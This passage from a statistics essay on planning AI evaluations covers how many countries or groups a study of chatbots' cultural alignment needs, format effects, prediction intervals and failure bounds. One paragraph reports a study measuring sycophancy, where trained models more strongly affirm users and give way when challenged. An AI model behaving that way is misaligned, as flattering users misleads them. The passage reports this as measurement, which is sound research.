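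Some of the spread in gains is noise from having only 265 questions. Zhao and colleagues calculated intervals for 11 differences in gain between pairs of groups, and only three of the intervals exclude zero. Democrats gained 6.1 points more than Republicans (interval 1.3 to 11.4), women 6.3 more than men (2.5 to 9.9), and never-married people 3.6 more than married or partnered ones (0.1 to 6.7). The last difference would not be statistically significant after correcting for 11 comparisons. None of the differences by education or income is distinguishable from zero.

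The widths of these intervals imply a noise variance of about 1.9 per group. Subtracting it from the observed variance of 5.7 leaves 3.8, so τ for the gain is about 2 points, with an interval of roughly 1.0 to 3.7. Even this estimate is optimistic, because the 13 groups are not independent draws. The same Americans appear in all five sets of categories (party, gender and so on). The amount of training data also differed between the sets, which is why Zhao and colleagues compare groups only within a set. They also trained each model only once per group, so some of the remaining spread may come from chance in training.

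They used a permutation test for the side effects on sycophancy. They calculated how much of the variation in each of seven measures was between groups, then shuffled the group labels 5,000 times to see how much would be between groups by chance. For validation, which measures how strongly a model affirms the user, the actual share was 44%, compared with 18% by chance. The share also exceeded chance for two measures of giving way when a user challenges an answer, but not for the other four measures. Randomly shuffled groups still have different averages, which produces the 18% and is the same noise that the subtraction removes from τ².

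### Differences that depend on the format

Subtracting σ²/n removes only the noise that comes from sampling people. If the model's answers depend on how a researcher lays out the questions, so do the country scores, and interviewing more people doesn't remove that effect.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five leading models 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had also answered. They reversed the order of the answer options or asked for an option's number instead of its text, neither of which changes the question's meaning. On a scale from 0 to 1, the human answers varied between countries with a standard deviation of 0.114, and the format changes often moved the models' answers by more than that.

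A shift of this size can reverse a ranking. Suppose people in one country average 0.45 on a question and people in another average 0.60. A model that answers 0.50 is closer to the first country. If a new format moves its answer to 0.62, the model is closer to the second, even though neither country's average has changed.

Response format alone can also create a spread between groups. In an earlier study, Mazeika and colleagues forced GPT-4o to choose between saving lives in different countries and concluded that it valued some nationalities above others. Khan and colleagues asked for similar comparisons on a four-point scale with no neutral option and also found a hierarchy of countries. When they added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it every time, so all 11 countries scored exactly 0.50 and the estimated τ fell from a positive value to zero.

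*Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Wang, 2026) traced one such effect to its cause. Wang had two small open models play respondents from the same round of the European Social Survey. On 11 of 42 questions, the main model ranked the thirty countries backwards. The correlation between its country averages and the real ones was −0.82 for the question of whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. On nearly all of these 11 questions, a higher number meant less of what was being measured, and the prompt gave only the numbers. Most of the reversals disappeared once Wang named the two ends of the scale in words. Wightman and colleagues named both ends in their prompts, which should protect their results from this error, but they did not test other wordings.

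Newer and larger models do not necessarily give more consistent answers. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) asked 12 models ten questions about values in 30 wordings, and also repeated one wording ten times. For each model and question, they added the standard deviation across wordings to the standard deviation across repeats, then divided the sum by the standard deviation between models. The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of 117 cases, meaning the noise was larger than the differences between models that researchers interpret as cultural. Nguyen and Ahmad acknowledge that adding standard deviations somewhat overstates the combined noise. But they could not fully measure random variation in the commercial models, so some of those ratios are too low.

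A researcher can adapt the split-half method by scoring every country under two formats and taking the covariance between the two sets of scores. This removes variation that appears under only one format and leaves the variation between countries that is common to both.

### Models that answer alike for every country

Country scores can also differ when the model gives the same answers for every country. In the study by Wightman and colleagues, each model answered once, without being asked to answer as anyone in particular, and the researchers compared that one set of answers with every country's. All the variation between countries therefore came from the people. The differences in how well the model matches each country are still real, but they don't measure its ability to adapt.

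Other researchers ask the model to answer as a person from a named country. Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025) did this with ten models and 20 countries in *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*. The answers for all the countries were close together near the middle of the scales. India appeared to be the best-aligned country only because Indian values are close to the global average. For every country except the United States, the distance of the country's values from the global average predicted the model's error almost perfectly.

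Sukiennik and colleagues therefore divide a country's distance from the global average by the model's error for that country. A model that gave the global average for every country would score 1. The United States scored 1.99, India 1.02 and Bangladesh 0.59. Fifteen of the 20 countries scored below 1, which means the models' answers for them were less accurate than the global average would have been.

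Eriksson and colleagues found the same weakness in GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which they tested in 2025 and 2026 by asking them to predict each society's average ratings. The spread between societies in the predictions was only 43% to 49% of the spread in the survey, or 47% to 54% with sampling noise removed. For a typical scenario, the correlation between predicted and real averages across societies was between 0.23 and 0.33. Prompting in the local language helped a little. Within a single society, the models spread their ratings across scenarios more widely than people did, so a general tendency to give similar ratings doesn't explain the narrow spread between societies.

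This rules out estimating τ from respondents simulated by a language model, although a company could simulate them in 100 countries at almost no cost. In Wang's tests, the simulated country averages had only 22% to 28% of the real spread, and averaging a country's neighbours predicted its level more accurately than the language model did. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025) reports a similar flattening of national differences in life satisfaction, even though the four models tested were given each person's country. Simulated samples keep some information about the order of countries. In *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026), Claude's country averages correlated with the real ones at 0.63 and 0.65 on two measures. But a correlation can be high even when the spread is far too small, and τ measures the spread. If τ is estimated at half its true value,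 the estimated between-country variance is a quarter of the true variance.

### Questions that mean different things in different places

Even if a model is perfectly stable, scores can differ because people in different countries understand or use the survey differently. A survey without this problem has what researchers call measurement invariance, which they test for in stages. Configural invariance means that the same questions belong together as measures of the same idea in every country. Metric invariance means that a given change in the underlying attitude changes people's answers by the same amount everywhere. Scalar invariance means that people with the same attitude give the same answers wherever they live.

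Wightman and colleagues cite a 2016 warning by Alemán and Woods that the value scales of the World Values Survey, which many alignment researchers use, lack configural and metric invariance outside advanced post-industrial democracies. They also cite Davidov, Schmidt and Schwartz, who found in 2008 that the personal-values questions in the European Social Survey reached metric invariance. Wightman and colleagues consider this stable enough for their comparisons. But an alignment score compares the answers themselves, so it also needs scalar invariance, which metric invariance doesn't guarantee.

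Scores can differ between groups because of how people use the answer scale. In some places people readily choose "strongly agree", while in others they prefer the middle of the scale. A model that tends towards middle answers will match people in the second group better, whatever either group believes. To see how much this could matter, Wightman and colleagues scored an imaginary model that always picks the midpoint. Its scores differed between demographic groups even though its answers reflected no opinions. This effect did not account for their main findings, but they think it may explain part of the results for the models that favour middle answers, including Mistral Large.

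Disagreement within a country is another possible cause, since no single answer can be close to everyone's when opinions are far apart. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) found no consistent relationship between how varied a country's opinions are and how accurately models simulate it.

Differences in who took part could also be mistaken for differences between cultures. Eriksson and colleagues used a survey in which, on average, 70% of respondents were students. Across 54 societies, they found a correlation of 0.98 between the students' averages and those of the full samples, so the large share of students probably did not distort the pattern much.

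Comparing two methods in the same countries removes much of the effect of people's answering habits, unless the new method changes how extreme the model's answers are. A method that only pushed the model's answers towards the midpoint of the scale would show its largest gains in the countries where people choose the midpoint most often.

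## Calculating how many groups a claim about the average needs

Once a researcher has a value for the spread between groups, a short calculation gives the number of groups a study needs. Suppose the chatbot company wants to claim that its new training method raises alignment scores on average across countries. The company will test the old and new methods in the same countries and calculate the gain in each. Before collecting data, it has to decide how many countries to test.

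The company first chooses δ (delta), the smallest average gain that would matter. This is a practical decision, since a gain of 4 points might justify switching methods while half a point would not. If the company instead uses the gain it hopes for, say 8 points, the study will probably miss a gain of 4.

The company also needs s, the standard deviation of the measured gain across countries. As with scores, s² = τ² + σ²/n, but τ and σ now describe gains.

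Finally, it chooses the conventional 5% level for the test and 80% power to detect an average gain of δ. The number of groups is then

K = [(t₁ + t₂) × s/δ]²

t₁ is how many standard errors the observed average must be from zero to count as statistically significant. If the true average gain were exactly that large, about half of all studies would not find a significant result. For 80% of studies to find one, the true gain has to be a further t₂ standard errors from zero. The standard error is s/√K, so setting δ equal to (t₁ + t₂) × s/√K and solving for K gives the formula.

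With very many groups, t₁ is 1.96 and t₂ is 0.84, the values for a bell curve. With few groups, both are larger because the study has to estimate s from the same K groups, so they come from the t distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom. Since t₁ and t₂ depend on K, the company has to try different values of K. If δ equals s, the bell-curve values give 7.8, which rounds up to 8 groups. But with 8 groups, the t values are 2.36 and 0.90, and the formula gives 10.6. With 10 groups, they are 2.26 and 0.88, and the formula gives 9.9, so 10 groups are enough.

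| Average gain divided by s | Average gain if s is 5 points | Groups for 80% power | Groups for 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 5.0 | 10 | 13 |
| 0.8 | 4.0 | 15 | 19 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 34 | 44 |
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 199 | 265 |

If gains have a standard deviation of about 5 points across countries, the company needs about 15 countries to detect an average gain of 4 points. With five countries of 1,000 people each, the power is about 27%, not the 40% or so calculated from the bell curve. Interviewing every inhabitant of those five countries would raise it to only 28%. A study of five groups reaches 80% power only when the average gain is about 1.7 times the standard deviation of gains across groups.

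Detecting a gain of one fifth of s takes 199 groups, roughly the number of countries in the world. If the claim covers only today's 200 or so countries, the finite-population correction reduces the number to about 100. Some published gains are this small. In the seven-country test of the SCPO training method, the average gain before tuning was 0.6 points, with a standard deviation of 2.9. Without the finite-population correction, a new study would need about 180 countries to detect an average gain of that size.

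### Why the spread of scores gives the wrong answer

A company that has tested only its old method knows how much scores vary between countries, and may be tempted to use that figure for s. But differences between countries that affect both methods equally cancel out of the gain, whose true variance is

τ²(old) + τ²(new) − 2r × τ(old) × τ(new)

where r is the correlation between the two methods' true scores across countries. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 5 points under each method. If r is 0.9, the gain has a standard deviation of only 2.2 points, and about 12 countries are enough to detect an average gain of 2. If r is 0.5, the standard deviation is 5 and the study needs about 51 countries. Both figures assume enough people per country to make σ²/n negligible.

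Testing the old method in some countries and the new one in others would lose this advantage. The company would then need about 100 countries for each method, or 200 in all.

Using the spread of scores can also lead a researcher to plan for too few groups. Zhao and colleagues studied 13 American demographic groups whose scores before training had a standard deviation of 1.6 points, but the gains from training had a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A researcher who wanted to detect an average gain of 2 points would plan for 8 groups using the first figure and 14 using the second.

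### Choosing a cautious value

K rises with the square of s, so an error in the spread causes a proportionally larger error in K. After subtracting noise, the same 13 groups gave a τ of about 2 points for the gain, with an interval of roughly 1.0 to 3.7. Ignoring noise within groups, a study designed to detect an average gain of 2 points needs 5 groups if τ is at the lower end of that interval, 10 at the estimate, and 29 at the upper end.

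*Bayesian Approaches to Designing Replication Studies* (2022) describes several ways to choose τ for a study that repeats an earlier experiment. Researchers can ask an expert, use an estimate from similar projects, or set an upper limit on the variation they would tolerate. The paper's example uses a limit. It treats a difference of 0.2 standard deviations as small and chooses τ = 0.05, so that 95% of true effects fall within a range 0.2 standard deviations wide.

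A tolerance limit is a poor choice for claims about unseen groups because it describes how much variation the researcher would accept, and the actual variation may be much larger. The upper end of an interval from earlier data is safer. If that makes the study too expensive, the company can solve the formula for the smallest average gain it could detect with the groups it can afford, and report that.

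The formula also assumes a simple design, with one gain per group and gains that roughly follow a bell curve. For other designs, researchers can simulate the study by generating thousands of artificial datasets with a known gain and a known spread, running the planned test on each, and counting how often it succeeds. That success rate is the test's power. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents discriminate between demographic groups when they act, uses simulation so that the power it reports applies to the test it uses. It also reports the estimated variation between groups alongside the random variation in the model's responses.

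### How precisely a study measures an average score

Some claims involve no comparison, such as a company's statement of its chatbot's average score. The company then needs enough groups to make the margin of error acceptably small. If n is large, the 95% margin of error, the distance from the estimate to either end of its interval, is about t₁ × τ/√K.

The table uses τ = 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1, close to the middle of the range that Wightman and colleagues found for ten models in thirty countries.

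| Groups (K) | t₁ | 95% half-width |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.78 | 0.031 |
| 10 | 2.26 | 0.018 |
| 20 | 2.09 | 0.012 |
| 30 | 2.05 | 0.009 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 0.005 |

An interval from five countries would be 0.06 wide, two thirds of the gap between Sweden and Bulgaria, the best and worst countries in that study. Narrowing the interval to 0.02 takes 27 countries, and narrowing it to 0.01 takes 99.

These are planning figures. A small study estimates τ only roughly, so the interval it reports may be much narrower or wider than planned. If the true τ is 0.025, the reported half-width from five countries falls between about 0.011 and 0.052 in 95% of studies, so a narrow interval may be due to luck. With thirty countries, the range is 0.007 to 0.012.

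### Dividing a budget between groups and examples

More groups always help, but each one may cost money before it supplies a single example. The company might have to translate its questions, hire a local survey firm and obtain legal advice. Let each new country cost c_g and each interview c_e, so that a study costs K(c_g + c_e n). The variance of the average is (τ² + σ²/n)/K. Multiplying the two removes K and gives

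τ²c_g + σ²c_e + τ²c_e n + σ²c_g/n

For a fixed budget, the best n makes this expression as small as possible. Only the last two terms depend on n. One rises with n and the other falls, and because their product is constant, their sum is smallest when they are equal. That gives

n = √[(c_g/c_e) × (σ²/τ²)]

*Bayesian Approaches to Designing Replication Studies* derives the same rule for experiments repeated at several laboratories and credits the equivalent rule for medical and educational trials to Raudenbush and Liu.

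Suppose adding a country costs $2,000 and each interview costs $5, with σ = 40 and τ = 5 as before. The cost ratio is 400 and the variance ratio is 64, so the best n is 20 × 8 = 160. The table compares designs that cost no more than $35,000, the price of interviewing 1,000 people in each of five countries.

| Countries | Interviews per country | Cost | Standard error (points) | 95% half-width (points) |
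|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,000 | $35,000 | 2.3 | 6.4 |
| 9 | 320 | $32,400 | 1.8 | 4.2 |
| 12 | 160 | $33,600 | 1.7 | 3.8 |
| 14 | 80 | $33,600 | 1.8 | 3.9 |
| 16 | 20 | $33,600 | 2.6 | 5.5 |

Moving from five countries to twelve cuts the half-width by about 40%, saves $1,400 and requires fewer than half as many interviews. Adding four more countries but interviewing only 20 people per country makes the estimate less precise, because the noise within countries outweighs the benefit of the extra countries.

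The company would do nearly as well with 80 or 320 interviews per country as with 160, so a rough guess at τ is good enough for dividing the budget. If the true τ were 2.5 or 10, the standard error with 160 interviews per country would be only about 6% or 3% above the lowest possible for the same money. But the same error in τ would change the number of groups required for a given power by a factor of about four.

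The replication paper shows that the cost of adding a group strongly affects the design. Its main example is an experiment on how people judge someone who uses a negative label for others. A single laboratory would need about 3,000 participants for an 80% chance of replicating the original result, while two laboratories would need about half as many in total. The cheapest design uses five laboratories if adding one costs as much as 30 participants, and two if it costs as much as 300.

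In many AI studies, adding a group is cheap because a survey has already collected the human answers and the researcher pays only for the model's. If adding a country costs no more than adding one example, the best n in the company's case is σ/τ, or 8. The cost per example can also differ between countries. For trials with a fixed number of clusters, *Optimal allocation of subjects in a cluster randomized trial* (2018) recommends sampling more people where sampling is cheap. This helps to divide interviews among countries already in the study, but extra interviews in cheap countries can't make up for leaving out expensive ones.

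### When more tasks do not make a ranking more reliable

Tests of AI agents have the same problem. An agent combines a language model with a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and turns its output into actions. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) analysed 22 agent benchmarks to find out whether their rankings of models would hold under other conditions. Their main dataset covers nine benchmarks, 54 models, 13 scaffolds and nearly 30,000 attempts at tasks, but each benchmark used only two or three scaffolds.

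They measured reliability on a scale from 0 to 1, as the share of the variation in models' scores that reflects lasting differences between the models. With an unlimited number of tasks in one benchmark, reliability can rise no higher than

σ²_M/(σ²_M + σ²_MA/n_a)

where σ²_M is the variance between models, n_a is the number of scaffolds, and σ²_MA measures how much a model's advantage depends on the scaffold. Scaffolds take the place of groups here and tasks the place of examples. A scaffold that helps every model equally doesn't appear in the formula, for the same reason that an easy country doesn't affect the comparison of two methods.

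In these data, adding infinitely many similar tasks would raise the reliability of model rankings by at most 0.10. Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, already has 300 tasks, and with infinitely many its reliability would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153. Hardy and colleagues found reliability between 0.94 and 0.99 when they ranked fixed combinations of model and scaffold instead. The same scores can therefore support a claim about the systems tested without supporting one about the models inside them.

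Adding benchmarks improved reliability more than adding tasks. For rankings meant to hold across different kinds of tasks, spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks raised the projected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. Running about 14 tasks from each benchmark would give a projected reliability of 0.71 and cost $8,144, compared with more than $47,000 for the full set of tests.

These projections assume that the benchmarks are similarly informative and that adding one has no setup cost, although adding a new country usually has a setup cost. Extra tasks are still worthwhile when differences between tasks are the main source of uncertainty. Adding tasks alone could raise two of the nine benchmarks above a reliability of 0.75.

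The number of human raters can also be the limiting factor. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three annotators rated the emojis that language models had chosen for 290 sentences. Removing one annotator could change which model ranked first, and one model ranged from first place to last. No number of sentences would give a reliability of 0.8 with only three annotators, but 27 annotators rating the same 290 sentences would be enough.

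Researchers can use a small pilot study to find the largest source of uncertainty before spending most of the budget. They estimate how much each source of variation contributes, then calculate the uncertainty under alternative designs. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) applies this method to tests in which one language model grades another's output. One or two sources usually accounted for most of the variance, most often the choice of grading model. Repeating the same query mattered much less. For a claim about cultures, the pilot has to include several groups, because τ can't be estimated from one country.

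### Where the rules of 15 to 50 countries come from

Researchers who skip the calculation often rely on a rule of thumb. Bryan and Jenkins found textbooks recommending minimums of 10 to 50 groups. They quote advice from the Centre for Multilevel Modelling that rules such as 15, 30 or 50 groups are "often personal opinions". Maas and Hox used simulations to derive a more specific rule for linear models: 10 groups for unbiased estimates of the regression coefficients, 30 for good estimates of variance, and 50 for accurate standard errors.

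These rules mostly concern whether the software's estimates and standard errors are trustworthy, which they may not be when there are few groups. A study can satisfy the rules and still have little chance of finding anything, because its standard errors can be accurate but very large.

Damian, Meuleman and van Oorschot (2022), in *Estimation of country-level effects in cross-national survey research using multilevel modelling*, simulated this second problem. A country-level effect is the relationship between a feature of a country, such as its wealth, and its people's answers. An AI study might find, for example, that a chatbot matches people less well in poorer countries. The simulated surveys had 1,000 people per country and an intraclass correlation of 0.10. The table shows the power to detect one such effect with a standard multilevel model fitted by maximum likelihood.

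| Countries | Small effect (0.10) | Medium effect (0.25) | Large effect (0.50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 13% | 23% | 60% |
| 20 | 11% | 24% | 70% |
| 30 | 11% | 31% | 86% |
| 40 | 12% | 38% | 93% |

A study of thirty countries is large enough to detect a large effect but would miss a medium one more than two thirds of the time. The paper's abstract gives higher chances of detection with thirty countries than its detailed results do: 40% for a medium effect and 20% for a small one.

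In the column for small effects, power doesn't improve between 15 countries and 40, mostly because false alarms inflate the figure for 15. When Damian and colleagues simulated 15 countries with no effect, this model still found one 12% of the time instead of the intended 5%. A Bayesian version, which combines the data with prior assumptions, had a false-alarm rate of 3%, and its power for a small effect rose from 5% with 15 countries to 10% with 40. Bayesian methods made the estimates more accurate but did not make up for the shortage of countries.

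The simulated power is close to what a simple correlation between the country feature and the country averages would give. On that basis, reaching 80% power requires about 29 countries for a large effect, 123 for a medium one and 780 for a small one. There aren't 780 countries, so no survey of today's world could reliably detect a small effect of this kind.

With thirty countries, the company has nearly 80% power to detect an average gain half as large as the spread of gains. But thirty can be far too few to explain why its method helps some countries more than others, because the company could reliably detect only strong relationships between a country's characteristics and its gain.

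### Power of 99.8% with ten countries

A study can also report very high power for a claim narrower than the one readers have in mind. Lertvittayakumjorn, Kinney and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations*, tested whether outside information makes a chatbot's writing more culturally informed. Google's Gemini wrote short stories set in ten countries in three ways: unaided, with passages from a purpose-built collection of cultural facts, and with web search results. Nine evaluators from each country rated stories set there on a scale from 0 to 4. Each evaluator gave 30 ratings, three for each of ten prompts.

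The ratings showed no significant difference between the three methods (p = 0.827). This result is informative only if the study could have detected a difference, so the researchers calculated its power. With 90 evaluators, the probability of detecting an effect of f = 0.2 or more was at least 0.998, where f is the spread of the true averages divided by the standard deviation of individual ratings. The abstract therefore describes the evaluation as adequately powered.

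That calculation treats the ten countries as fixed. It shows that the study would very probably have found a difference of that size among people like these evaluators in these ten countries. It does not account for how much the benefit of a web search might vary in countries outside the study. Adding evaluators would push the power closer to 100% even if no countries were added.

For a claim about countries in general, K is 10. According to the earlier table, ten countries give 80% power only if the average difference between two methods is at least about as large as its standard deviation across countries. If the benefit of a web search varied between countries with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the study could reliably detect an average benefit of 0.3 points or more. It could easily miss an average benefit of 0.1 points, no matter how many people rated the stories.

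A separate test in the study found no sign that the three methods worked differently in different countries (p = 0.651), which suggests that the benefit may vary little between them. An interval estimate of that variation would have shown how large it could still be. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues acknowledge that a more comprehensive study would need a wider range of national and regional cultures. The same limit applies to one of their multiple-choice tests, in which a web search significantly improved Gemini's accuracy, because its roughly 34,000 questions were all about the same ten countries.

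## Calculating how many groups a claim about the next group needs

Testing enough groups to measure a method's average performance does not show how it will perform in any one group. Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, illustrate this with two sets of medical trials. The first contains eight real trials of human albumin for critically ill patients, whose results differ no more than chance would explain. The second contains 80 invented trials whose results vary widely, some in opposite directions. Both sets give the same average effect, and they have the same standard error because the second set's extra trials offset its greater variation. A doctor who saw only the averages could not tell a consistent treatment from one that helps in some places and harms in others.

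Meta-analyses, which combine the results of several studies, often find a clear average effect that may not hold in a new study. *Prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis based on confidence distributions and Edgington's method* (Kronthaler and Held, 2025) cites an analysis by IntHout and colleagues of the Cochrane database, a large collection of medical reviews. The analysis covered meta-analyses whose average effect was clearly different from zero. In about 70% of them, the range of plausible effects for a new study included no effect or an effect in the opposite direction. In 20%, the range included an opposite effect at least as large as the average.

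### A range for the next group's score

A prediction interval is a range meant to contain the result for one new group. Let s be the standard deviation of the K tested groups' scores. A new group's score will differ from the tested average for two reasons. The new group lies some distance from the population mean μ, which contributes a variance of s², and the tested average is itself off by a variance of s²/K. Adding the two gives the interval

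mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/K)

where t comes from the t distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom. The table compares its half-width with that of an interval for the average.

| Groups (K) | Half-width for the average | Half-width for the next group |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.24s | 3.04s |
| 10 | 0.72s | 2.37s |
| 30 | 0.37s | 2.08s |
| 100 | 0.20s | 1.99s |

The range for the next group never gets narrower than about 1.96s, however many groups a study tests. Most of the possible narrowing comes with the first ten groups or so.

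The chatbot company's five countries had a mean of 70 and a standard deviation (s) of 4.7. The 95% interval for the average runs from 64 to 76, but the interval for a sixth country runs from 56 to 84. The untuned SCPO training method was tested in seven countries, and the range for an eighth runs from a loss of 7.0 points to a gain of 8.2.

Mistral Large and Claude Opus 4.6 had almost the same average in the thirty-country study by Wightman and colleagues. But for another country like those thirty, the interval is wider for Claude Opus 4.6 (0.64 to 0.77) than for Mistral Large (0.67 to 0.74).

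The formula requires exchangeable groups whose scores follow a bell curve. Higgins and colleagues also mention a rule that holds for any distribution: at least 95% of values lie within 4.47 standard deviations of the mean. They call the resulting intervals impractically wide. Using the rule also requires knowing the true mean and standard deviation.

### How noise within groups affects the range

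Because s includes the noise from sampling people, the interval above predicts the score that the company would measure in the next country with the same number of interviews. To predict the country's true score, the company should remove the noise from the part that describes the new country:

mean ± t × √(τ² + s²/K)

With 1,000 people in each of five countries, this barely matters, because the half-width only falls from 14.4 points to 14.0. With 50 people per country and a true τ of 5, s would be about 7.5, and the half-width would be about 23 points for a measured score but 17 for a true one.

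Higgins and colleagues proposed this second formula for meta-analysis, where each study counts as a group, but with K − 2 degrees of freedom to allow for the uncertainty in τ. Using K − 2 widens the company's half-width to 16 points. *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* calls this use of the t distribution an ad hoc modification, and in simulations it works well only in some conditions.

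In one example, Higgins and colleagues combined 14 studies of how well people with eating disorders switch between tasks. The interval for the average deficit was clearly above zero, from 0.19 to 0.53 standard deviations. The prediction interval ran from −0.01 to 0.74, so a new study population might show no deficit. A Bayesian analysis that allowed more fully for uncertainty about τ, the standard deviation of true effects across studies, gave a wider prediction interval, from −0.12 to 0.84.

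Partlett and Riley (2016), in *Random effects meta‐analysis*, tested the formula on 10,000 simulated meta-analyses under each of many conditions. They measured coverage, the percentage of intervals that contained the true effect in a newly drawn study. The results below are for studies of equal size. The ratio in the first column is τ² divided by the noise variance of one study's result (σ²/n in the chatbot example).

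| τ² ÷ noise variance | 3 studies | 5 studies | 7 studies | 10 studies | 100 studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.6% | 94.9% | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.6% |
| 1 | 100% | 92.8% | 89.0% | 88.3% | 94.9% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 95.0% | 89.6% | 87.2% | 94.5% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 99.2% | 96.8% | 93.9% | 91.5% |

For the chatbot company, the ratio is about 16 with 1,000 people per country and 0.8 with 50. Interviewing more people therefore makes the stated 95% more trustworthy, even though it hardly narrows the range. Unequal study sizes also lowered coverage. With a ratio of 0.5 and one study ten times larger than the others, coverage was about 85% for seven or ten studies.

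Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026) found in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* that low coverage often occurs because the estimate of τ is zero when the true τ is not. The resulting interval allows for no variation between groups. Newer methods avoid this by considering many values of τ compatible with the data. Kronthaler and Held's program draws a plausible τ, then a plausible average given that τ, and finally a new effect. It repeats this 100,000 times and reports the middle 95% of the new effects. In their simulations, coverage was usually close to 95% with more than three studies.

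The choice of method can change the conclusion. Kronthaler and Held analysed seven trials of corticosteroids for patients hospitalised with COVID-19. The estimate of τ² was 0.03, but its interval ran from 0 to 2.13. The Higgins formula gave a 9% probability that the drugs would show no benefit or cause harm in a new setting, while the method that fully allowed for uncertainty about τ gave 26%. For iron treatment of heart failure, *Frequentist prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis via confidence-distribution propagation* (2026) reports that the average suggested a benefit, but every method's prediction interval included the possibility of no effect.

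Correct coverage is still only an average over many studies. Mátrai and colleagues measured how much of the true distribution each interval covered. In one simulation with five studies and large variation between them, a newer method's intervals covered about 95% of true effects on average. But around 60% of the intervals covered more than 99%, while a few covered only 20% to 60%. A company with results from five countries can't tell whether its own interval is one of those that cover too little.

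### What no failures in K groups can rule out

A company may care less about the chatbot's exact score in the next country than about whether it fails there. The company sets a cutoff for failure, such as 60, and counts how many tested countries score below it.

If a share p of all groups would fail, the probability that K randomly chosen groups all pass is (1 − p)^K. The largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of this is

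p = 1 − 0.05^(1/K)

This is the upper 95% confidence bound on the share of groups that fail. For ten or more groups, 3/K is a good approximation. The formula requires that the groups be drawn independently at random and that the cutoff be chosen before anyone sees the scores. It doesn't assume a normal distribution or require an estimate of τ.

If one group fails, the bound is the value of p at which the probability of no failures or one failure is 5%:

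(1 − p)^K + K × p × (1 − p)^(K−1) = 0.05

| Groups tested | Share that could still fail after no failures | Share that could still fail after one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 66% |
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 20 | 14% | 22% |
| 29 | 10% | 15% |
| 59 | 5% | 8% |

A chatbot that succeeds in all five countries tested could still fail in almost half the world's countries. All 13 American demographic groups in the study by Zhao and colleagues gained from preference training. Those groups overlap, but even if they were 13 independent draws, up to 21% of similar groups could fail to gain.

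A company that wants to show that at most 5% of groups fail should plan for at least one failure. Even if the true failure rate is 2%, 59 randomly chosen groups will all pass only about 30% of the time. Allowing for one failure raises the required number of groups from 59 to 93, or from 29 to 46 if the target is 10%. The company has to decide before testing how many groups to test and how many failures to allow, because adding groups after a failure until the result meets the target would raise the risk of a false claim above 5%.

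When the full list of groups is short, the upper bound on the share that fail is slightly lower. If a company tests 59 of the world's roughly 200 countries at random and finds no failures, it can rule out nine or more failing countries with 95% confidence. Up to eight of the 141 untested countries could still fail.

Noise can also make a group pass when it should fail. A country with a true score of 58 should fail a cutoff of 60, but it would pass about 36% of the time with 50 interviews and about 6% of the time with 1,000. Since the formula treats each pass as correct, a study with few examples per group can underestimate the failure rate.

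### Ranking groups without assuming a distribution

The lowest score among the tested groups can serve as a lower bound on the next group's score. After testing K countries, the company draws one more. If all K + 1 are exchangeable and no scores tie, each is equally likely to score lowest, so the new country scores lowest with probability 1/(K + 1). It scores highest with the same probability.

 The probability that it scores at least as high as the lowest tested country is therefore

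K/(K + 1)

Nine groups are enough for a 90% lower bound on the next group's score, and 19 are enough for a 95% one. A range from the lowest tested score to the highest needs more groups, because the next score can fall outside it on either side. With K groups, the range contains the next score with probability (K − 1)/(K + 1), which reaches 95% only at 39 groups. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas, 2018) gives the general condition that such a two-sided range needs at least 2/α − 1 observations, where α is the accepted chance of a miss.

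With five countries, the lower bound holds with only 83% probability and the two-sided range with 67%. The bell-curve formula can give a 95% interval for five countries only because it uses an assumed distribution to fill in what the data don't show.

The ranking argument applies to scores measured in the same way on the same number of examples in every group, and it depends entirely on the groups being exchangeable. *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (2025) uses results from other UK regions to predict how well a risk model will perform in London, assuming the regions are exchangeable. Anyone who expects London to be unusual should reject that prediction, however many regions contributed to it.

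### Why one question needs 19 groups and the other 59

The two numbers are easy to confuse because both involve 95% and the lowest tested score. With 19 groups, there is a 95% probability that the next group scores at least as high as the lowest one tested. With 59 groups, the company can be 95% confident that at least 95% of all groups score at least that high.

The first probability averages over all possible outcomes, including which 19 groups the company drew. On average, 5% of all groups fall below the lowest of the 19 tested, but this share varies from study to study. The probability that it exceeds 5% is 0.95^19, or about 38%. In one study out of 20, more than 14.6% of groups fall below the lowest tested group. With 59 tested groups, the probability that the share exceeds 5% drops to just under 5%.

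A company can reasonably use 19 groups if it plans to enter one country. If it plans to enter dozens of countries based on one study, it needs the stronger guarantee, because an unlucky sample would mislead it about all of them.

### Predicting individual people in a new group

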